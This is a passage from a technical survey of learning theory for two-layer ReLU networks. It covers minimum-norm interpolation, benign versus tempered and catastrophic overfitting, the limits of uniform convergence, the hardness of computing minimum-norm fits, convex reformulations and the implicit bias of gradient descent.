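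$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{8\ln(2d+2)}} .$$

For 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs, this is about $27\sigma$, and it doubles whenever $n$ quadruples. For other targets, the norm of the fit can fall below this by at most the target's norm. A class that allows such norms has a Rademacher bound of at least $\sigma$ for every $n$, so the error bound no longer shrinks as the sample grows.

The same growth occurs in kernel methods. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved that fitting noise exactly with a fixed, bounded kernel requires a root-mean-square norm of at least order $\sigma\sqrt n$.

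The correcting network of E and colleagues gives an upper limit. It can fit residuals $r$ with path norm at most $\sqrt{2/\lambda_n}\,\|r\|_2$, and for pure noise $\|r\|_2$ is about $\sigma\sqrt n$. With the earlier estimate that $\lambda_n$ is of order $n^{-3/d}$ for evenly spread inputs, the norm is at most of order

$$\sigma\,n^{\frac12+\frac{3}{2d}},$$

apart from factors that depend on $d$. The exponent is close to one half in high dimension but equals 2 in one dimension.

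A direct calculation confirms the exponent of 2. Suppose $n$ inputs are spaced $1/n$ apart, the target is flat, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and straight lines join neighbouring points. The slope at input $i$ changes by $n(\varepsilon_{i+1}-2\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_{i-1})$, which has mean absolute value $\sqrt{12/\pi}\,\sigma n\approx1.95\,\sigma n$, so the total over all inputs is about $1.95\,\sigma n^2$. As before, no interpolant has a smaller total change of slope. With $\sigma=0.1$, the total is about 1,900 for 100 points and 7,700 for 200.

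Random inputs increase the norm further, because the slope between two neighbours is inversely proportional to their distance. Among $n$ random points, the smallest gap is typically about $1/n^2$, so the closest pair alone can contribute a slope of order $\sigma n^2$. The total over all neighbouring pairs is of order $\sigma n^2\ln n$.

With norms this large, the earlier error bounds grow with $n$, but the risk itself may not, because an upper bound can be loose. To find the actual risk, we need to know the shape of the minimum-norm fit.

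### The shape of the fit in one dimension

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, worked out this shape for weight decay that includes the biases. After balancing, a neuron $a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx+c)$ costs $|a|\sqrt{w^2+c^2}$. Its graph bends at $\tau=-c/w$, so the cost equals the slope change $|a||w|$ multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. They allow the network a linear term that adds nothing to the norm, and prove that the smallest cost of representing $f$ is then

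$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\sqrt{1+x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx .$$

The extra weight breaks ties between interpolants. In the earlier example with training points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$, the functions $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)+\mathrm{relu}(x-2)$ and $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$ both had norm 2 when biases were free. Their norms are now $\sqrt2+\sqrt5\approx3.65$ and $2\sqrt{3.25}\approx3.61$, so the single neuron has the smaller norm. The weight $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is strictly convex, so merging two bends in the same direction into one between them lowers the norm.

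Boursier and Flammarion proved that the minimum-norm interpolant is unique and has at most $n-1$ bends. It has the fewest bends of any interpolant unless the straight-line fit curves the same way through six or more consecutive points. They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small data set. With a penalty on the biases, the final function had two bends, the fewest that could fit the data, while without the penalty the bends were scattered.

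A fit with few bends can still overshoot noisy data. It saves a bend by extending a line past a data point until it meets the next line, as the single neuron does between $x=1$ and $x=2$ in the example. When the lines are steep, the overshoot can be much larger.

### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Joshi and colleagues used this description to find the risk of minimum-norm fits to noisy labels. They assume that the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, the target has bounded slope, and the noise is independent of the input. They measure the error by $\mathbb E|f(x)-y|^p$, which is the absolute error for $p=1$ and the squared error for $p=2$.

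Overfitting is benign if the risk tends to the best possible value as $n$ grows, tempered if it tends to a larger but finite value, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. The table gives the results as multiples of the target's error, which comes entirely from the noise.

| Exponent | Random inputs, with high probability | Random inputs, average over training sets | Evenly spaced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
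| $1\le p<2$ | at most of order $1/(2-p)$ | infinite | bounded |
| $p\ge2$ | tends to infinity | infinite | bounded |

The bounded entries hold for every noise distribution for which the target's error is finite. For a zero target and Gaussian noise, Joshi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of order $1/(2-p)$ and the divergence for $p\ge2$. With random inputs and squared loss, the minimum-norm fit to noisy labels is therefore catastrophic, even though the same estimator's risk vanishes when the labels are clean.

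For comparison, another fit joins neighbouring points with straight lines and stays constant beyond the two end points. At a fraction $t$ of the way from one input to the next, its error for a flat target is $(1-t)\varepsilon_i+t\varepsilon_{i+1}$. The mean square of this error over the gap is $\tfrac23\sigma^2$. More data make the zigzags narrower but do not reduce their typical height, so the overfitting is tempered. Joshi and colleagues proved that this fit is tempered for every $p$.

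### Why close inputs cause spikes

The minimum-norm fit mostly follows the straight lines between neighbouring data points. It can differ only in gaps where the straight-line fit bends the same way at both ends. There it lies within the triangle formed by the line across the gap and the extensions of the lines on either side. If the straight-line fit bends the opposite way at the next input beyond each end, the minimum-norm fit follows the extended lines to the tip of the triangle.

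Suppose that four neighbouring inputs have labels $-1$, 1, 1 and $-1$, and that the fit reaches the tip, where the line through the first two points meets the line through the last two. If the gaps between inputs are equal, the tip is at a height of 2. If the outer gaps shrink to a tenth of the middle one, the lines become ten times as steep and the tip rises to a height of 11.

Two close inputs with different labels force a steep line between them. This line adds little error in the narrow gap between the inputs, but the minimum-norm fit extends it into the wider adjacent gap. A tall spike in that gap requires a close pair of inputs on each side, because the spike's height is of order $\sigma H$, where $H$ is the gap's width divided by the width of the larger of its two neighbouring gaps.

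The factor $1/(2-p)$ comes from how often large values of $H$ occur. The gaps between uniformly random points behave like independent exponential variables divided by their sum, from which we can calculate

$$\Pr(H\ge t)=\frac{2}{(t+1)(t+2)} .$$

A ratio of at least 10 occurs in one gap in 66, and a ratio of at least 100 in one gap in 5,151. Since the probability falls like $1/t^2$, the average of $H^p$ behaves like

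$$\int_1^\infty t^{p-1}\,t^{-2}\,dt=\frac1{2-p}\qquad\text{for } p<2,$$

and is infinite for $p\ge2$. Weighting each spike by the width of its gap changes only the constant.

At $p=2$ the divergence is slow. Among $n$ gaps, the largest ratio is of order $\sqrt n$, and cutting off the integral at that ratio gives $\tfrac12\ln n$. This estimate suggests that the mean squared error grows like $\sigma^2\ln n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million would only double it. For larger $p$, the tallest spike dominates and the growth is of order $n^{p/2-1}$.

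On an even grid, every ratio is 1, and spikes are at most about twice as tall as the zigzags. The divergence therefore requires irregular gaps as well as noise.

The infinite averages for $p<2$ come from the edges of the interval. Between 0 and the first input, the fit extends the line through the first two data points, so the error can be large when those two inputs are close together. The distance from 0 to the first input exceeds $t$ times the distance between the first two inputs with probability $1/(1+t)$, so the ratio of these distances has an infinite mean. In a typical training set, the edge interval has a width of about $1/n$ and contributes almost nothing, but rare training sets make the average infinite.

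The result also depends on whether the norm includes the biases. If it leaves them out, the spiky fit and a version of the straight-line fit with suitable ends are both minimum-norm interpolants. The squared error of the spiky fit diverges, while that of the straight-line fit stays bounded within the range of the data, so in this case the norm alone doesn't determine whether overfitting is catastrophic.

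If the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$, clipping the fit to that range keeps every error to at most 2. The squared error is then at most twice the absolute error, which stays bounded. Clipping therefore makes the overfitting tempered, but the clipped fit still follows the noise between many pairs of points, so its risk does not approach the best possible value.

### Fixed dimensions above one

In several dimensions, the closest results concern other norms. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, measure a function by the sizes of its derivatives up to order $k$, each through the integral of its $r$-th power. They consider interpolants whose norm is at most $\gamma$ times the minimum, with $k$ between $d/r$ and $1.5\,d/r$. With noisy labels, enough data and high probability, all of these interpolants have an excess risk of at least

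$$C\,\gamma^{-rd/(kr-d)},$$

where $C>0$ does not depend on $n$. In three dimensions with $r=2$, for example, the result covers $k=2$ and the exponent is $-6$.

The proof builds an interpolant by placing a bump around each training input. The norm of this interpolant is an upper bound on the minimum norm, which limits how sharply a near-minimal fit can change. Around a badly mislabelled input, the fit must therefore be wrong throughout a ball whose radius is proportional to the typical spacing between inputs, $n^{-1/d}$. Each ball has a volume of order $1/n$, and the number of such inputs grows in proportion to $n$, so the total affected volume does not shrink as $n$ grows.

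Kernel methods fail in a similar way. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) describes earlier proofs that minimum-norm fits to noisy labels do not approach the best possible risk for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions and for a range of Sobolev kernels in every fixed dimension.

These theorems do not cover the path norm, and it appears to be an open question how minimum-norm ReLU networks overfit noise when the input dimension is fixed and greater than one. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) describes growing evidence that ReLU networks do not overfit benignly, but the evidence it cites for noisy data comes partly from Joshi and colleagues' theorem for one-dimensional inputs.

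Benign overfitting can occur even in low dimensions. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan achieve it with two-layer ReLU networks for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in any fixed dimension $d\ge2$. They initialise most neurons to be active only on tiny caps of the sphere. In the kernel approximation to training, the remaining neurons learn a smooth estimate of the target, while those on the caps fit the leftover noise with narrow spikes. The root-mean-square size of the spikes on fresh inputs is at most $\sqrt{n\,a^{d-1}}$, where $a$ is twice the initial radius of a cap. This bound tends to zero if $a$ shrinks fast enough as $n$ grows.

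In one dimension, the minimum-norm fit passes through noisy labels with wide spikes, because halving a spike's width doubles its slope changes and so increases the norm. Narrower spikes would harm fewer predictions.

### Classification and high-dimensional inputs

In classification only the sign of the output counts, so the error a spike causes depends on its width, not its height. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied inputs whose true label is always $+1$, with each training label flipped with probability $\eta$. Training with the usual classification losses tends towards networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights, subject to every label times its output being at least 1.

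For one-dimensional inputs and large samples, they proved that any such network misclassifies a fraction of new inputs that lies between constant multiples of $\eta^5$ and $\sqrt\eta$. The lower bound holds because, in each run of five neighbouring inputs with flipped labels, the network must be negative throughout at least one gap between inputs. If the network is also a local minimum of the norm problem, the error is proportional to $\eta$. Overfitting is therefore tempered, and the error does not diverge as it does in regression with squared loss.

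The same authors proved that overfitting becomes benign when the inputs are uniform on a sphere whose dimension grows polynomially with the sample size. If the norm is within a constant factor of the minimum, the error falls exponentially with the dimension. Biases matter here because they let a neuron be active only on a small cap around a mislabelled input. Without a bias, every neuron is active on half the sphere, and overfitting can be catastrophic. In experiments with intermediate dimensions, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign.

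### Linear regression

In minimum-norm linear regression, high dimension can make exact fits harmless. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a model in which all features are Gaussian. Each input has a few signal features, which determine the target, and a very large number of junk features, which do not affect it. The junk features of each input have a total variance of $\lambda$, spread evenly among them.

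When there are enough junk features, the junk parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with squared lengths close to $\lambda$. If the signal features leave residuals $r$, fitting them with the junk features takes weights of squared norm $\|r\|_2^2/\lambda$. The minimum-norm fit with signal weights $w$ therefore minimises

$$\|w\|_2^2+\frac{\|r\|_2^2}{\lambda} .$$

The exact minimum-norm fit acts as ridge regression on the signal features alone, balancing training error against the norm. The junk features absorb the label noise but hardly affect new predictions, because the junk part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to the junk parts of the training inputs. If the ridge penalty $\lambda$ grows more slowly than the number of training examples $n$, the excess risk tends to zero.

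Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler proved general conditions for this behaviour in 2020. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, restate them for the case where all the noise-fitting directions have equal variance. The signal must lie in far fewer directions than the number of examples, $n$. There must be far more than $n$ noise-fitting directions, and their total variance must be small compared with $n$.

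A merely moderate excess of features is not enough. With $D$ Gaussian features, Zhou and colleagues calculated the expected squared error of the best possible interpolant, which uses the target and the input distribution to choose among all exact fits. It is

$$\frac{D-1}{D-1-n}\,\sigma^2,$$

which is about $2\sigma^2$ with twice as many features as examples, and $1.11\,\sigma^2$ with ten times as many. The smallest achievable value without fitting the noise is $\sigma^2$.

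The effect of label noise also depends on the norm. Barzilai and Shamir extended benign overfitting to minimum-$\ell_p$ fits for every $p>1$, but the number of noise-fitting features must grow ever faster with $n$ as $p$ approaches 1. For $p=1$ they found a counterexample in which the features are random signs of suitable size and the excess risk can grow at least like $\sigma^2\ln n$. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier results, that the excess risk for $p=1$ is of order $\sigma^2/\ln(D/n)$ when the features are Gaussian with equal variance and the target is sufficiently sparse, so halving it requires squaring $D/n$.

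The benign overfitting results for minimum-$\ell_2$-norm linear regression may not carry over to ReLU networks, because the path norm adds up absolute output weights, as the $\ell_1$ norm does.

### Uniform convergence among exact fits

The usual proof cannot explain benign overfitting even in models where it occurs. In the junk-feature model, the squared norm of the minimum-norm fit is about $\sigma^2n/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ grows with $n$ but more slowly. The class of linear predictors with norms up to this size has a Rademacher bound of about $\sigma$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows, just as for the two-layer networks that fit noise.

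Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest difference between population and empirical risk over this class tends to infinity, at a rate of at least $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$, so a tighter bound on this difference would not solve the problem. The difference grows because the class contains predictors whose whole norm lies in the direction where the sample estimate of the variance is least accurate.

Choosing a smaller class does not help if the bound must hold in both directions. Reversing the signs of all the junk features gives an equally likely training set. If the labels are pure noise, the predictor trained on the reversed set outputs $-y_i$ where the original label is $y_i$. Its average squared error on the original set is therefore about $4\sigma^2$, while its population risk is about $\sigma^2$. The difference of $3\sigma^2$ is larger than the $\sigma^2$ that a proof of benign overfitting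 would need.

The argument works again when it covers only predictors with zero training error. Among interpolants with norm at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest population risk tends to

$$\alpha^2\sigma^2 .$$

An interpolant whose norm exceeds the minimum can place the extra norm only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. Fresh inputs have a variance of at most about $\lambda/n$ in those directions. The extra squared norm is $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2n/\lambda$, so it adds at most $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2$ to the risk.

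At $\alpha=1$ the limit is $\sigma^2$, the best possible risk. If the norm is 10 percent above the minimum, the excess risk can be $0.21\,\sigma^2$ however large the sample is. With clean labels, a constant factor in the norm only multiplies a bound that tends to zero. The result is therefore much more sensitive to how closely the optimiser approaches the minimum when the labels are noisy.

Such proofs also need exact constants. Srebro and colleagues' bound for smooth losses has the right form, but its numerical factor is about $200{,}000\,(\ln n)^3$, whereas benign overfitting requires a factor of 1. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) note that later work extended uniform bounds to predictors that nearly interpolate the data.

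### Trading training error against the norm

The remedy for noisy labels is to stop requiring an exact fit. Consider a norm-constrained estimator $\hat f$ whose limit is the target's norm, and suppose that the network can represent the target. The target then meets the constraint, so $\hat R_n(\hat f)\le\hat R_n(f^*)$. If population and empirical risk differ by at most $g$ for every function in the class, then

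$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R_n(\hat f)+g\le\hat R_n(f^*)+g\le R(f^*)+2g .$$

The limit on the norm no longer depends on the noise, and $g$ again shrinks as $n$ grows. The excess risk is at most $2g$, which tends to zero at the rates already given for penalised and constrained networks. Joshi and colleagues note that in their one-dimensional setting, balancing training error against the norm makes the risk converge to the best possible value and keeps its average over training sets finite.

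The estimator should leave a training error close to the target's, which is about $\sigma^2/2$ when measured as half the mean squared error. With 100 evenly spaced points, $\sigma=0.1$ and the target $\mathrm{relu}(x-\tfrac12)$, this is 0.005. Reducing the training error to zero would raise the total change of slope from 1 to about 1,900.

If the weight decay penalty shrinks to zero while the training set stays the same, the solution approaches an exact fit and the spikes return.

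## Whether training finds the minimum-norm network

The error bounds for clean labels apply to an exact minimum-norm fit, but training takes small steps on a non-convex loss and may not find one. The bounds keep the same rate if the trained network's norm is within a constant factor of the minimum. Training with weight decay achieves such a norm if the optimiser comes close enough to the smallest penalised loss. For gradient descent without a penalty, comparable guarantees exist only in special cases.

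### How close is close enough

Let $Q$ be the smallest norm of any exact fit, which is at most the target's norm when the labels are clean and the network is wide enough. Suppose training finds an exact fit with norm at most $\kappa Q$. Compared with the minimum-norm fit, the dimension term is then at most $\kappa$ times as large in the $1/\sqrt n$ bound with clipped outputs, and at most $\kappa^2$ times as large in the $1/n$ bound. In both cases, about $\kappa^2$ times as many examples make up for the larger norm. The rate stays the same as long as $\kappa$ does not grow with $n$.

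With weight decay, the fit need not even be exact. Write the penalised loss as $J=\hat R_n+\lambda N$, where $N$ is half the sum of squared weights, biases included. A balanced minimum-norm fit has $J=\lambda Q$, so the smallest possible value of $J$ is at most $\lambda Q$. Any network whose penalised loss is at most $\kappa$ times the smallest value therefore satisfies

$$N\le\kappa Q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R_n\le\kappa\lambda Q .$$

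With $\lambda=1/n$, the training error is at most $\kappa Q/n$, which is small enough to preserve the $1/n$ rate up to logarithmic factors. For example, if $Q=2$ and $\lambda=0.001$, a network with $J=0.004$ has a norm of at most 4 and a training error of at most 0.004.

With noisy labels this tolerance can disappear, as in the junk-feature model.

### The cost of computing the minimum

Most hardness results concern networks with few neurons. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proved that finding the best two-layer ReLU network of a given width is NP-hard even with two input variables, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. It also proved that deciding whether four ReLU neurons can fit a data set exactly is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension, which is evidence that the running time must involve a power of $n$ that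 grows with that dimension. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) proved W[1]-hardness even for training a single neuron on very sparse inputs with binary labels.

*Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proved that training a small network is NP-hard, but that an algorithm can find an exact fit in polynomial time when the first hidden layer is wide enough. As with random features, though, the norm of such a fit may be far above the minimum.

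Finding the smallest norm remains hard in high dimension, however wide the network is. By a general duality result for norms, this problem is about as hard as finding the single neuron that best matches given numbers $z_i$:

$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le1}\ \Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\mathrm{relu}(u\cdot x_i)\Bigr| .$$

Suppose the inputs come in opposite pairs $x_i$ and $-x_i$, and every $z_i$ is 1. Each pair then contributes $|u\cdot x_i|$, and the maximum is the greatest possible length of a sum $\sum\pm x_i$ with one term per pair. Choosing the best signs includes, as a special case, the NP-hard max-cut problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Liu and colleagues likewise describe optimisation over Barron space as normally NP-hard.

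### An exact convex program

The minimum can be computed when the inputs have low rank. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) rewrites training with weight decay as a convex problem, which has no suboptimal local minima.

They group neurons by activation pattern, the set of training inputs on which a neuron is active. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each input in pattern $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A neuron with this pattern and input weights $u$ has outputs $D_iXu$, which are linear in $u$.

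Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight can be merged by adding their rescaled input weights. The merged neuron has the same pattern, and by the triangle inequality its norm is no larger than the two norms combined. The program therefore needs only one vector $v_i$ for a positive neuron and one vector $w_i$ for a negative neuron in each pattern:

$$\min_{v,w}\ \tfrac12\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i-w_i)-y\Bigr\|_2^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^P\bigl(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\bigr).$$

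Linear inequalities keep each vector within its own pattern. Pilanci and Ergen proved that this problem has the same minimum as the original if the network has enough neurons, and $n+1$ are always enough. Splitting each non-zero vector into balanced input and output weights gives an optimal network. As the penalty weight $\beta$ goes to zero, the solutions approach minimum-norm exact fits.

The difficulty is the number of patterns, $P$. For data of rank $r$,

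$$P\le2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\le2r\left(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\right)^r,$$

and the program has $2dP$ variables. For 1,000 examples with three input variables, there are at most about a million patterns and six million variables. With ten input variables, the limit on the number of patterns is about $5\times10^{21}$. The running time grows like $(n/r)^{3r}$, which is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed rank but exponential when the rank grows with the dimension. This does not contradict Froese and Hertrich's hardness result for two inputs, because their hard cases involve networks that are too narrow for the convex program.

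*The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to other piecewise linear activation functions. Convolutional networks with small filters can have low rank even when the images are large. With $3\times3$ filters, the rank $r$ is at most 9, but the factor $(n/r)^{3r}$ is still about $10^{55}$ for 1,000 image patches.

Pilanci and Ergen reduce the computation by sampling random patterns and solving the smaller program. They report that this often worked better than ordinary training. But the sample can leave out the best patterns, so the solution may have a norm above the minimum.

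Duality can bound how far a fit's norm is above the minimum. If numbers $z_i$ make the maximum in the single-neuron problem at most 1, then every exact fit has norm at least $\sum_iy_iz_i$. In the earlier example with inputs 0 and 1 and labels 1 and 0, where the norm includes biases, $z=(2,-1)$ gives a lower bound of 2. Both interpolants in that example have norm 2, so both are optimal. Checking that $z$ meets the condition means solving the single-neuron problem, which is hard in high dimension.

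### Minimum-norm fits through weight decay

Park and colleagues proved when the minimisers of the weight decay objective converge to a minimum-norm interpolant. They assume clean labels, inputs whose distribution has tails that decay at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and a target with finite norm $\|f^*\|$, where the norm leaves out biases. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the width $m$ must go to infinity and the penalty weight $\lambda$ to zero, with

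$$\frac{1}{\lambda m}\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\ln n}{\lambda\sqrt n}\to0 .$$

The penalty must therefore shrink more slowly than both $1/m$ and $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$, or the approximation and sampling errors could exceed the penalty on the norm. For example, $m=n$ and $\lambda=n^{-1/4}$ satisfy both conditions.

Under these conditions, every sequence of minimisers has a subsequence that converges uniformly on every bounded region. The limit equals the target on the support of the data distribution and has the smallest norm among all functions that do. If several functions share that norm, different subsequences may converge to different ones. The same holds for approximate minimisers, provided their objective values divided by $\lambda$ tend to the smallest norm.

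With probability at least $1-1/n^2$, the mean squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{\|f^*\|^2}{m}+\|f^*\|^2\,\frac{\ln n}{\sqrt n}+\lambda\|f^*\|,$$

apart from higher-order terms and factors that depend on the size of the inputs. The conditions make the last term the largest, so this bound falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. In return, the theorem describes the network's behaviour in regions without data, which an average error over fresh inputs cannot do. For a fixed training set, the condition on $n$ disappears and $\lambda$ only has to shrink more slowly than $1/m$.

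### Comparing optimisers with known solutions

The theorem does not guarantee that an optimiser reaches a minimiser. Park and colleagues tested whether training reaches one on problems with known minimum-norm solutions. In one dimension, they trained networks of 200 neurons to fit $|x|$ at 15 evenly spaced points between 1 and 2 and at their mirror images between $-2$ and $-1$. Every convex function that fits these points and has slopes of $-1$ and 1 at the two ends has a total slope change of 2, the minimum. The minimum-norm interpolants therefore range from $|x|$ to $\max(|x|,1)$, which is flat between $-1$ and 1.

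They compared gradient descent with and without momentum, Adam, and L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. For each optimiser they tried three sizes of initial weights and weight decay of 0, 0.002 and 0.005. Without weight decay, small initial weights led to convex fits close to $|x|$, while initial weights ten times as large often led to non-convex fits, whose norm is above the minimum. Weight decay made the fits convex even from large initial weights, but left a training loss of up to about 0.001. The initial scale and weight decay mattered much more than the choice of optimiser.

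A second experiment used inputs in 3, 15 and 31 dimensions. The target was 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball, with no training inputs in between. In odd dimensions from three upwards, exactly one minimum-norm solution is radially symmetric. Networks of 12,000 neurons had average profiles similar to this solution, with or without weight decay. However, Park and colleagues rescaled the solution horizontally to match each profile, by a factor of about 3.5 in 31 dimensions. They justify this by noting that the exact solution is almost zero well inside the unit ball, so a narrower version fits nearly as well and has a smaller norm. Even so, the match is better evidence about the shape of the fit than about its norm.

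In 31 dimensions, Adam's solution had the expected average shape, but half the sum of its squared weights was about 1,600, roughly ten times the value for the other optimisers. Adam's neurons may be unbalanced, in which case this sum exceeds the path norm, so the function may not have a large norm. A generalisation bound based on the measured sum would still be much weaker.

### Gradient descent in linear models

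Gradient descent can favour small norms without any penalty, an effect known as implicit bias. Linear regression shows how. For predictions $w\cdot x$ and squared loss, the gradient is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i ,$$

a combination of the training inputs. If training starts from $w=0$, the weights therefore always remain a combination of the training inputs.

Suppose that training converges to an exact fit $w$. Any other exact fit has the form $w+h$, where $h\cdot x_i=0$ for every training input. Since $w$ is a combination of those inputs, it is perpendicular to $h$, and

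$$\|w+h\|_2^2=\|w\|_2^2+\|h\|_2^2 .$$

So $w$ has the smallest Euclidean norm. For example, with the single input $(3,4)$ and label 25, gradient descent from zero reaches $(3,4)$, which has norm 5. Starting from $(4,-3)$, it reaches $(7,1)$, which has norm about 7.1. In general, gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to its starting point.

### A single ReLU neuron

In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) showed that the same argument works for one neuron with a strictly increasing activation function. The labels then determine $w\cdot x_i$ at every training input. A ReLU neuron, however, fits a label of 0 whenever $w\cdot x_i\le0$, and its gradient vanishes on inputs where it is inactive.

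They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on three training examples. The inputs are $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$, with labels 16, 18 and 0. The minimum-norm fit is $(5,-1,0)$ for every $\gamma\ge0$. When training starts with all weights at zero, the second weight first increases, which activates the neuron on the third input if $\gamma>0$. Training then reduces the output on that input, pushing the third weight below zero. Once the neuron is inactive on that input, the third weight stops changing and stays negative. For $\gamma=5$, it ends between $-0.22$ and $-0.20$.

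Changing $\gamma$ thus changes which solution gradient flow reaches, although $(5,-1,s)$ is an exact fit for every $s\le0$, whatever $\gamma$ is. Vardi and Shamir used rotated and rescaled versions of this example to prove that if a function of the weights is always smallest, among all exact fits, at the one gradient flow reaches, then the function must be constant, except possibly at zero. It therefore cannot be the Euclidean norm or any other informative measure of size.

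The norm in the example is still less than 0.1 percent above the minimum. Vardi and Shamir also proved that if gradient flow from zero converges to an exact fit, the norm is at most twice the minimum. Let $w^*$ be the minimum-norm fit. Because the ReLU never decreases, each example's contribution to the gradient either moves $w$ towards $w^*$ or leaves the distance unchanged to first order. The distance to $w^*$ therefore never exceeds its initial value $\|w^*\|_2$, and by the triangle inequality the final weights have norm at most $2\|w^*\|_2$. So for one neuron, the impossibility result does not change the rate of the error bound.

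The proof does not extend to several neurons, because swapping two neurons of a minimum-norm network gives another minimum-norm network, and approaching one of them can increase the distance to the other. When the output weight of a single neuron is also trained, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of the two layers constant, so layers that start small stay nearly balanced. Vardi and Shamir argued that no function of the weights can describe any preference of gradient flow beyond this balance. Their argument relies partly on numerical evidence that the same example behaves similarly in this setting, and they did not prove a factor-of-two bound here.

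### Perpendicular inputs

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that gradient flow finds an exact minimum-norm network if all training inputs are perpendicular to each other. Gradient flow trains both layers of their $m$-neuron network, starting from balanced random weights of scale $\lambda$. For sufficiently small $\lambda$, training reaches zero loss. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the final network approaches an exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and therefore the smallest variation norm.

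Training has four phases:

- **Alignment.** The weights stay tiny while the neurons turn towards a few directions.
- **Positive labels.** One group of neurons grows until it fits the positive labels.
- **Negative labels.** Another group grows until it fits the negative labels.
- **Convergence.** The remaining error falls exponentially.

The order of the two fitting phases depends on which labels have the larger sum of squares. The first three phases take time proportional to $\ln(1/\lambda)$, so smaller initial weights make training slower, but they bring the solution closer to the minimum norm.

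For inputs of length one, the minimum norm is the sum of two square roots, one of the sum of the squared positive labels and the other of the sum of the squared negative labels. With labels 3, 4 and $-2$, it is $5+2=7$. A network with a separate neuron for each example would have norm $3+4+2=9$. The minimum-norm network has a smaller norm because it fits both positive labels with one neuron.

The theorem requires at least one neuron with a positive output weight that is initially active on every positively labelled input, and one with a negative output weight that is initially active on every negatively labelled input. A random neuron meets the condition for $k$ positive labels with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, because its activations on perpendicular inputs are independent. That is one neuron in 2,048 for ten positive labels and one in about $2\times10^{15}$ for fifty. Boursier and colleagues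 note that the network need not be overparameterised, but with random initial weights the required width grows exponentially with the number of labels of each sign. The theorem also requires $n\le d$, because the inputs must be perpendicular.

### Nearly perpendicular inputs

Random inputs in a very high dimension are nearly perpendicular to each other. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one or two neurons trained on such inputs by gradient descent with small but finite steps. The output weights are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$. A network with two neurons whose output weights have opposite signs can fit both positive and negative labels.

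The initial weights are small and make each neuron active on every training input. After one step, the positive neuron is active only on inputs with positive labels, and the negative neuron only on the others. These patterns then stay fixed, so each neuron behaves like a linear regression on the examples that activate it.

Let $\tau$ be the total variance of an input's coordinates, which equals $d$ if each has variance 1. Lai and colleagues proved that, with high probability, each neuron ends at a distance of order

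$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\tau}}$$

from its minimum-norm solution when both signs make up a fixed share of the labels. The upper and lower bounds have the same order, so the gap is real. It comes from the first step, which pushes each neuron away from inputs whose labels have the opposite sign. The neuron then becomes inactive on those inputs, and later steps do not undo the push.

In high dimension, the two solutions are very close only in absolute terms, though Lai and colleagues describe them as very close without this qualification. The minimum-norm weights have length of order $\sqrt{n/\tau}$, so the relative distance does not vanish as the dimension grows. Each neuron keeps a leftover component from the first step, but at the step sizes in the theorem these components at most roughly double the total squared norm, so the norm stays within a constant factor of the minimum.

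For labels of similar size and inputs with equal variance in every direction, the theorem requires $d$ to be at least a constant times $n^2$. For 50,000 examples, this means billions of input variables, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR-10. A single neuron with random initial weights can also get stuck, because if it starts inactive on an example with a positive label, that example may never affect training. Lai and colleagues' partial results for more neurons require groups of neurons that start active on separate sets of examples.

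### Wide networks that stay near their initial weights

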